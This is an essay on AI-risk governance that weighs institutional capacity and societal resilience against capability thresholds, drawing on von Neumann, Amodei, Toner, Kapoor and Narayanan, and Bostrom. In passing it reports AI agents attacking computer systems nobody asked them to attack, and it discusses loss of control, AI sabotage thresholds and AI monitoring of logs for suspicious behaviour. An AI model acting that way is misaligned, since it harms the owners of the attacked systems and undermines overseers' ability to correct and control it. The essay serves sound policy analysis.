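# Political cooperation, conflict and complex technology as a frame for managing AI risk

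## What does the frame claim, and where does it come from?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm. A terrorist could use it to design a weapon, a government could use it to dominate its rivals, or an AI system could pursue aims that nobody gave it. Technical research on these dangers studies what AI systems can do and how to make them behave. An older tradition studies the society that has to live with a powerful technology. Applied to AI, it treats the danger as a race in which people must get better at cooperating and defending themselves faster than dangerous capabilities grow and spread. On this view, the outcome depends on institutional capacity, meaning the ability of governments, firms and international bodies to agree on rules, enforce them, and prepare for and recover from harm.

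The argument has three steps. First, destructive capability keeps growing and reaching more people. Second, how much harm follows depends on whether cooperation, which reduces attempts to cause harm, and defence, which reduces how many succeed, grow faster than this capability. Third, effort should therefore go into institutions more than into identifying particular dangerous capabilities. No single text sets out all three steps. The closest modern statement is *Which Future?* (2026), a talk by Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, though he would not fully accept the third step.

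### Growing power, and what holds it back

Nearly every powerful technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Nielsen argues that this is because the same control over nature can help or harm. Gene therapists who want a virus to carry a treatment into human cells have to learn how viruses spread and evade the immune system, which somebody planning a pandemic would also want to know. Technologies also differ in who can get hold of them. Nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas an AI model, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out, spreads cheaply once its developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

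AI is advancing fast enough to make this urgent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI models had struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier and were now beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. In June, he noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models write most of the code at the major AI companies. In September, he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He also described an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

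More destructive power does not necessarily mean more harm. The harm a capability does in a year is roughly the number of serious attempts to use it, times the share that succeed, times the damage of each success. If technology makes each success ten times as damaging, harm stays level as long as the number of successes falls to a tenth. Any combination of fewer attempts and a lower success rate can achieve this, such as half as many attempts, each with a fifth of the old chance of success. Nielsen uses fire as an example of a society taking defence seriously. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on safer materials, meeting building codes and detecting fires, rather than trying to make matches safe.

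The word "attempt" fits misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm. It fits misalignment less well, because there the system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The worst outcome of misalignment is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), classifies loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. Nielsen calls loss of control a special case of a wider problem, too much concentrated destructive power. Whether he is right matters because laws that can deter a terrorist may have no effect on an AI system.

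Defence on the scale of the fire code moves, in Nielsen's words, "at the speed of institutional change, not technological change". Scholars of regulation call this lag the pacing problem, and *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives reasons for it. Developers know more about a new technology than the people who govern it, interest groups lobby to keep arrangements that suit them, and good rules have to anticipate effects before those effects become hard to change.

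Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the race into symbols. They write C_AI(t) for the consequential capabilities of AI at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI does. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

and it widens whenever the first term rises faster than the second. They are careful about how little this proves. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the subtraction is shorthand. A gap can widen while safeguards keep a comfortable margin, and a gap that has not moved in years may already be unsafe. Levels matter, then, as well as rates. Their control term also leaves out recovery after a disaster, which institutional capacity includes.

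The frame favors putting effort into institutions rather than watching for particular capabilities, mostly because any list of dangerous capabilities is incomplete. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would do nothing. If experts can miss that in a device they built themselves, a government is unlikely to foresee everything AI will make possible, and an agency or health system that copes with surprises is useful whichever surprise arrives. The rival approach relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards apply. Nielsen accepts the case for institutions only in part. Because "the structure of reality is not legislated", he counts governance and policy as only a small part of the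 work, and much of the rest is engineering.

### Three claims that travel together

People who hold this view tend to conflate a claim about history, a claim about causes and a piece of advice, each of which needs different evidence.

The frame's historical claim is that cooperation and defence have so far kept up with destructive power. The journalist Robert Wright has a general theory of this kind, that cooperation grows as societies become more complex. The most popular example is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nielsen is impressed by that record but distrusts it. He credits Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov with each stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. If peace twice depended on one person's decision, it could reflect good luck as much as good institutions.

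The causal claim is that institutions are the reason things went as well as they did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a modest version of this claim, that the regimes that govern nuclear technology "likely deserve some credit" for the absence of nuclear terrorism over nearly eighty years, despite failures such as North Korea. Institutions deserve only some of the credit because scarcity also matters. Bomb-makers need fissile material, and the nuclear states' institutions can guard it effectively because it is scarce. Once model weights are released, there is no equivalent scarce material to guard.

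The advice is about where to put additional time or money, and it does not follow from the other two claims. Institutions might matter more than anything else and still be so hard to change that a small team achieves more by measuring what models can do. Someone could also reject the optimistic history and accept the advice, because if cooperation is falling behind, that is a reason to work on it.

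### Von Neumann's diagnosis

John von Neumann's *Can we survive technology?* (1955) contains most of the frame's first half. Von Neumann, a mathematician and a founder of game theory, the study of strategic choice, sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission when *Fortune* ran the essay that June. He wrote that industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology since the mid-eighteenth century by expanding geographically. Because human reaction times and habits stayed the same, faster transport and communication mostly let people run larger operations over larger territories rather than finish operations sooner. By 1955, he argued, those territories had reached the size of the planet and left no room to expand, and even a minor advance in nuclear weapons might settle a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

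Von Neumann then considered remedies. He thought banning the most dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Military secrecy tries to separate them, and he thought its successes would last perhaps half a decade. A lasting ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and a world able to enforce one would already have solved its political problems. Abolishing war appealed to him more, but he recalled that the revulsion against war after 1918 had faded within twenty years. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", together with new political forms that nobody could design reliably in advance. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and near the end he raised the race between two rates, asking whether people could make the necessary adjustments fast enough.

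His diagnosis has held up better than his forecasts. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that deliberate control of the climate was probably coming, but neither happened. This mildly supports the advice about institutions, since a government that had planned around his list would have prepared for the wrong things. His case against bans is harder to reconcile with that advice. If strong international institutions can only work in a world that already cooperates, then telling people to build them comes close to telling them to solve the problem of cooperation first.

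### Amodei's version

Seventy years later, Amodei opened *The Adolescence of Technology* with the same doubt. He wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough for it. The title comes from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence.

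Amodei adds a mechanism that is missing from von Neumann's account, which was about states. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and so far few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a great deal to lose, while the disturbed loner who might want to release one lacks the skill. AI that can coach anyone through the process would give the loner that skill. Amodei takes seriously the objection that such people may not have the patience for months of laboratory work, and he thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become possible. But he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious over millions of people and several years.

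Amodei's remedies face a cooperation problem. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons, and in some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. A competitor that drops its classifiers saves that money. Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if neither had.

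States face a similar trap. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in response. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened any country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. Jervis thought cooperation was still possible. Players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely have reasons to cooperate that players of a single round lack. He found that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, so a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. Good defence therefore makes cooperation easier, in addition to stopping attacks. AI may make cooperation harder. Amodei worries that whoever leads could use AI to build better AI and keep pulling ahead, and a government that believes this of its rival will be reluctant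 to risk being cheated even once.

Cooperation here includes treaties, such as the existing ones against biological weapons, as well as shared technical standards, domestic law and restraint among firms. Domestic law includes the transparency rules for large AI developers in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As an example of restraint among firms, Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

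Amodei's views only partly support the frame. In January he called himself a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception, and he wanted democracies to stay ahead by denying China advanced chips. He also called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind about slowing and said companies should pace the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. The two-rates picture had become a policy proposal, and it now included the idea that people can influence either rate.

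### How the frame could be wrong

Some capability may be so destructive that averages stop mattering. The rough calculation of attempts and successes suits a world that can recover from a disaster and learn from it. Nielsen fears that AI will uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that would end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. Halving the number of attempts to use such a technology would only delay the disaster.

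Defence may also have too many gaps to rely on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment because protection would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction. Amodei has a similar worry about biology, where a pathogen spreads by itself but detection and vaccination must be organised across whole populations.

Staying ahead of authoritarian governments might matter more than cooperating with them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) treats a lead for the United States and its allies as essential, which makes cooperation secondary. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei from the Toda Peace Institute, argues instead that governance cannot be limited to one coalition if the risks are as large as Amodei believes.

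The problem may instead be fundamentally technical. Even under a perfect treaty, researchers would still have to work out how to build an AI system with the right aims. A treaty could give them more time, but that would help only if they could use it to make progress. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that period were too weak to learn from.

Another risk is that the frame explains too much. People can attribute any catastrophe to institutions that failed and any avoided catastrophe to institutions that held. Unless the frame's supporters say beforehand what adequate capacity would look like and how to tell if it is falling behind, no outcome could disprove the claim that institutions are decisive, and the claim gives governments very little help in deciding what to do.

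## Do institutions matter more than capability thresholds?

Even if institutions are decisive, they must still determine when to act. Capability thresholds are the most common attempt to decide this in advance, and companies and lawmakers have built much of AI safety policy around them. Critics argue that thresholds bind only the few developers who reach a capability first, and that the capability soon spreads to people the thresholds don't restrain. They would rather prepare society for that spread.

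### How a threshold works

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think a framework should measure both how dangerous a model is (by its score on a test of hacking skill, for example) and how good its safeguards are. If the danger score reaches a set level before the safeguards reach their own required level, the company should stop developing or releasing the model until the safeguards meet it.

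Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. AI crosses the lowest when it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It crosses a higher threshold when it can stand in for the few hundred specialists who could design a new kind. The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that organisations rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The last threshold covers AI that does AI research. AI crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause.

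Anthropic lists what it plans to do at each threshold and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists nearly match for known weapons but not for automated research. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical activity in its own AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. The standard it recommends to the industry is much harder to meet, because a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use its AI to cause a catastrophe.

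The first version of the policy, in 2023, had no such split. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026, citing the competitive trap that Amodei had described. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay only if it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it lost its lead.

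Lawmakers wanted something easier to measure than capability, and the European Union chose computation. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, but can't test the model's capabilities until there is a model. Developers of models above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Laws also make use of the company frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework, and under California's SB 53 a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

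### Knowing when a model has crossed the line

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic stated in a filing for investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Yet in a document dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

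Both statements can be true, since the policy allows Anthropic to meet a threshold on the basis of expectation. But the July policy requires Anthropic to seek a full outside review for reports on particular models that have crossed the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a finding about the company's general direction which duties have begun.

The other companies' frameworks are mostly vaguer. Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve against 65 criteria, and the scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without defining them. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers that nobody has listed yet, the same weakness that the Castle Bravo test exposed in weapons design. The grading is harsh because it applies the standards of older industries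 to a young one. It also covers written promises rather than conduct, and it predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, much of the shortfall was a matter of choice, since a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Even a clear capability threshold would measure at most part of the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, argues that capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A test may show that a model can find flaws in software, but it can't show how many people will try to exploit them or how well the targets defend themselves.

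### Why a dangerous capability gets cheaper

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the best-known case against relying on thresholds to stop misuse in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. This approach is called nonproliferation, the attempt to prevent a dangerous technology from spreading to more actors.

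Toner's objection depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced AI at any given time, whatever it can do, while a fixed-capability target covers one particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, whoever has it. Frontier targets are practical because training the best model takes a vast computing cluster, which few organisations can build, and export controls on chips can limit the number that do. But those controls can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, and eventually eight chips will be enough to run a model with the ability that caused concern a few years earlier.

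The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls because researchers find training methods that need less computation and because chips improve. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, according to figures collected in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computation than GPT-3 required.

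Trends like these make a fixed threshold such as the EU's less useful over time. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a rate that Anthropic uses for illustration in its policy. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could then be matched in just over two years by one that takes 10^24, which would be just as dangerous but fall well below the threshold. If the largest training runs also triple in size each year, the frontier will by then have moved to about 10^26. Regulators who leave the threshold unchanged will cover more and more ordinary models and miss those that match the models they first worried about but take less computation to train. Raising the threshold to keep up with the frontier would exempt the ordinary models but miss even more of the dangerous ones.

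Nuclear controls depend on material being scarce. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. She expects the same of AI controls if governments try to make them permanent.

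Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During it, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They can help power companies rework their security, require firms that make DNA to screen their orders, stockpile protective equipment, and plan how to recover from a large attack. AI companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun.

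The plan depends heavily on how long a buffer lasts. Toner wrote that a task needing a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. The estimates measure different things, since a model can be public long before it fits on a home computer. But an attacker can rent a server, so the shorter figure matters more. Few governments can overhaul hospital security in a few months. Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also leaves AI takeover out of her argument.

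### What spreading does to the number of attacks

Some simple arithmetic shows how much work the buffer has to do. Section 1's count of serious attempts breaks down into the number of people able to attack and the chance that each of them tries, so that

successful attacks per year = capable actors × chance that each tries × chance of success.

Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to carry out some attack, 1% of them try each year, and 10% of attempts succeed. That gives ten attempts and one success a year. If AI gives the same skill to a million people and the rates stay the same, there would be a thousand successes a year. To get back to one, the chance of trying multiplied by the chance of success must fall from one in a thousand to one in a million. If 1% of people still try, defenders must hold the success rate to one in 10,000. If police reduce the share of people who try by the same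 factor as defenders reduce the share of attempts that succeed, each must achieve about a 32-fold cut.

Cutting the danger from each capable person a thousandfold takes about ten halvings. If the skill takes ten years to spread, society has to halve the danger once a year, which is fast but imaginable. If it takes two years, society has to halve the danger every ten weeks, and if it takes six months, every eighteen days. Delay is therefore very valuable, even to people who think nonproliferation must eventually fail.

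All these numbers are invented, and the real ones would change as more people gained the capability, because the newcomers would differ from the original thousand. Amodei's worry about the disturbed loner suggests that a larger share of them would want to attack, while their inexperience would make them fail more often. But the calculation does show that safeguards on a model limit the number of capable actors only while the capability stays with developers who use safeguards. After that, the harm depends on how many people try, how many succeed and how much damage they do.

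Bernardi and colleagues sort the available measures in nearly the same way. They describe a chain in which a capability is developed, spreads and is used harmfully, causing an initial harm and then a wider impact. Thresholds, safeguards and release rules act on development and spread. The measures they call adaptation act later, and they divide these into avoiding, defending and remedying. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can avoid some attempts by keeping staff contact details private, and the state can deter others by prosecuting. The company can also defend itself by training staff and limiting who may open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can remedy some of the damage, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones. Avoiding lowers the chance that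 people try, and defending lowers the chance that they succeed. Remedies reduce the damage that each success does, so they don't appear in the formula.

Some adaptation happens without a plan, as when pedestrians learn to look out for cars. Bernardi and colleagues think most of it needs a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and checking whether they worked. This process can be slow. They point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

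### Resilience needs the institutions that are weakest

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm from any source. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest heavily in it instead of restricting what AI companies may release. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation. In their account, a measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypasses the usual democratic process. They don't rule such measures out, but they think each feature calls for a stronger justification.

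Their main fear is that restrictions would escalate. A government serious about keeping a capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would have to start again with the next dual-use technology. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

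Kapoor and Narayanan look to computer security for a better model. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years. Defenders used them too, with deeper access to their own systems than attackers had, and the tools became a standard part of defence. They admit that the wider history was rough, and that 15-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites. Whether the pattern holds for AI depends on the balance between offence and defence. Even on their account, it looks less likely to hold for schools, hospitals and small public agencies, which have software to protect and hardly anyone to protect it. They also concede that attackers can use a new capability without the slow reorganisation that a business needs.

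The most damaging point against their proposal, which they make themselves, is that it relies on institutions that are struggling. Resilience requires legislatures to pass budgets, agencies to work together, and thousands of local bodies to act on warnings, whereas restricting a handful of companies takes one determined president. "We are not great at normal policymaking," they write of the United States, where decades of accumulated procedures and veto points have weakened the government's ability to get things done. They still prefer resilience because a better policy process would help with every later technology, while a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo a system of restrictions. That is a reasonable long-term argument, but it offers little to anyone who expects the dangerous capability next year.

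Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies, but those costs then fall on hospitals, schools and taxpayers. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn that technology companies already use the word "resilience" in promotional material and in arguments against regulation, and that it can shift responsibility onto the people their products affect.

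### Can anyone measure institutional capacity?

To replace capability thresholds with institutions, or even to supplement them, governments need a way to tell whether their institutions are good enough. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to provide one. It adapts methods from disaster planning and sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as reliance on digital services or poor public health. Coping capacity covers what a country can do immediately after a shock, including emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as rules on screening DNA orders or a supply of trained security staff.

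They applied the framework to Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, and the results were mixed. Australia had a perfect score for real-time disease surveillance on an international health security index, but only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 across the rich countries of the OECD. It did not require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, ranked Australian cybersecurity in the top tier of its index, as a role model for other countries. Yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024, so the index alone would have made the country look better prepared than it was.

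Some of the evidence Gandhi and colleagues used was thin. One source was a Queensland survey of six hospitals, only two of which had held chemical or biological response training in the previous year. Another was a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave the national response plan when grading it against a NATO standard. A larger problem was that they had not defined adequate resilience or collected the same data for other countries, so they could list Australia's weaknesses but could not say whether it was resilient enough. They also left out loss of control, because nobody had yet defined it well enough to assess a country's readiness for it.

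This begins to address the problem that the frame explains too much. If a government publishes such indicators before a disaster, its critics can check them afterwards. But an institutional measure with no pass mark is worse than the vague capability thresholds it might replace. Simons and colleagues have since extended the method to companies and tested it on Microsoft's public documents, but they have not set a pass mark.

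### Bostrom's black ball

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the most serious challenge to the critics of thresholds, who assume that a society can absorb some successful attacks and improve. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and notes that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

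Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but others would have made the same discovery. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but the dismissed students would have tried to guess why, and fragments would still have been everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been lost and that the survivors would have lived under constant surveillance and summary executions, an outcome he calls optimistic.

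A target of one success a year is no longer tolerable if a single success could end civilisation. If a million people are capable of trying, keeping the chance of any success in a century to 10% means that each person's yearly chance of trying, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, must be about one in a billion, a standard no police force or health service has come near.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost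 everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely; many act from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could exploit these weaknesses.

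| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors gain by using a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Global governance strong enough to bind major powers |
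| Type 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | International rules that every state enforces |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even cooperating actors go ahead | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided that nobody less cautious follows |

Ordinary deterrence does little against a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. It could take anywhere from one person to many thousands, a range of several orders of magnitude. Halving their number covers about a third of one order of magnitude, or 5% of a range spanning six.

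### How much policing, and at what price?

In Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, disaster follows only if the default condition persists, and two of that condition's three features are institutional failures. People often cite the hypothesis to show that some capabilities overwhelm any institutions, but Bostrom does not claim this. He thinks that preventive policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, whereas stopping technology altogether is unrealistic and changing people's motives would give only partial protection. He therefore agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that the outcome depends on institutions, but they disagree about how powerful those institutions would have to be.

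Bostrom sketches the far end of the scale in his "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious, and the officers can send a drone or the police. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person each year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output.

The loss of liberty is harder to quantify, but some rough numbers help. Bostrom supposes that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable group, which means at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. A system that caught all of them and wrongly accused only one innocent person in 10,000 would also accuse 800,000 innocent people, or about a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would accept imprisoning innocent people at this ratio after a few great cities had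 been destroyed. He may be right about the public, but the system would still be appalling, and it would need to be far more accurate than anything existing police forces have.

He concedes that surveillance could protect despots from revolt and make everyone else cautious and conventional, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to rule. Stronger states could also make some vulnerabilities worse, since the governments that fought the bloodiest wars in history were unusually able to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens. More institutional capacity is therefore not always safer, because a state that can stop any terrorist may also be better at starting a war.

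Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears may leave no time to respond. Building a surveillance system takes years, and an international agreement can take decades, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He suggests that states could build the system beforehand and leave it mostly switched off, though he admits that its mere existence would make oppression more likely.

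The argument is weakest on probability. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says the case for these powers is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is likely. Nobody has a good estimate of that likelihood, so a government can't use the argument to decide how much freedom to give up. The urn metaphor also makes the danger look more fixed than it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Bostrom allows for this by proposing that people speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that defences arrive first.

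His smaller proposals are also much closer to the critics' than the Panopticon suggests. He would have a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order, rather than let anyone buy a machine that makes it. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan also want DNA orders screened. People who disagree completely about the worst case can support the same law now, and it would be useful whichever of them is right.

### A threshold can tell institutions when to act

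Somebody has to notice when Toner's buffer starts. She praises the trials in which companies measure how much their models help people to make biological weapons, because these give governments early warning. A threshold used this way only has to set off preparations while there is still time for them, even if it doesn't keep the capability from spreading. Anthropic has a version of this in its policy on new kinds of weapon, under which it will identify the most worrying ways to make them and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

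Institutions can make thresholds more sensible. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could relax or tighten their safeguards depending on how well prepared a country is. A model with some hacking ability is less alarming where power companies fix their software promptly. Jackson and colleagues review a related proposal to set thresholds as probabilities of harm, taking society's defences into account, and to tie them to responses such as audits or pauses in deployment. Because pathogens cross borders, the relevant defences against them would often be those of the least prepared country.

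A warning must also reach someone with the power to act on it. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because no one could hold its competitors to the same promise. It now says that third parties should ideally oversee all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Without such oversight, developers are likely to abandon a threshold when keeping to it becomes expensive.

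How early a warning must come depends on how long institutions take to act. If a law on DNA screening takes two years to pass and put into effect, and the buffer lasts six months, the warning has to come eighteen months before any model has the dangerous ability. Governments would have to act on a forecast, because there would not yet be a model with that ability to test.

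## Has conflict risen or fallen as technology has become more complex?

People who expect institutions to keep up with technology often appeal to history. Over thousands of years, technology has become far more complex and people have learned to cooperate in much larger groups. If more complex technology helped cause this growth in cooperation, AI might bring about some of the cooperation needed to manage it.

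"Complex" can mean several things here. A modern fighter jet has far more parts than a biplane and takes more kinds of specialist to build. Its makers rely on longer supply chains, which leave firms and countries more dependent on one another. The jet is also harder to understand, and probably no single engineer understands all of it. These changes can have opposing effects on conflict. A country that buys its computer chips from a rival has more to lose from a war, but the rival can threaten to stop selling them. A weapon with thousands of parts is beyond most terrorists, but it can fail in ways that surprise its owners.

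### Why complexity might bring people together

In *Nonzero* (1999), as Scialabba (2026) summarises it, Robert Wright argues that evolution makes organisms and societies more complex and that complexity favours cooperation. He starts from game theory, which distinguishes zero-sum games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, from non-zero-sum games such as trade, where both can gain or both can lose. He attributes much of the growth of cooperation in human history to technology. A road or a telegraph line lets people deal with partners they couldn't reach before, so they have more to gain from each other. Societies that exploit this grow richer and stronger, and others copy them or lose to them. War also encourages cooperation within a group, because people under attack have a strong reason to work together.

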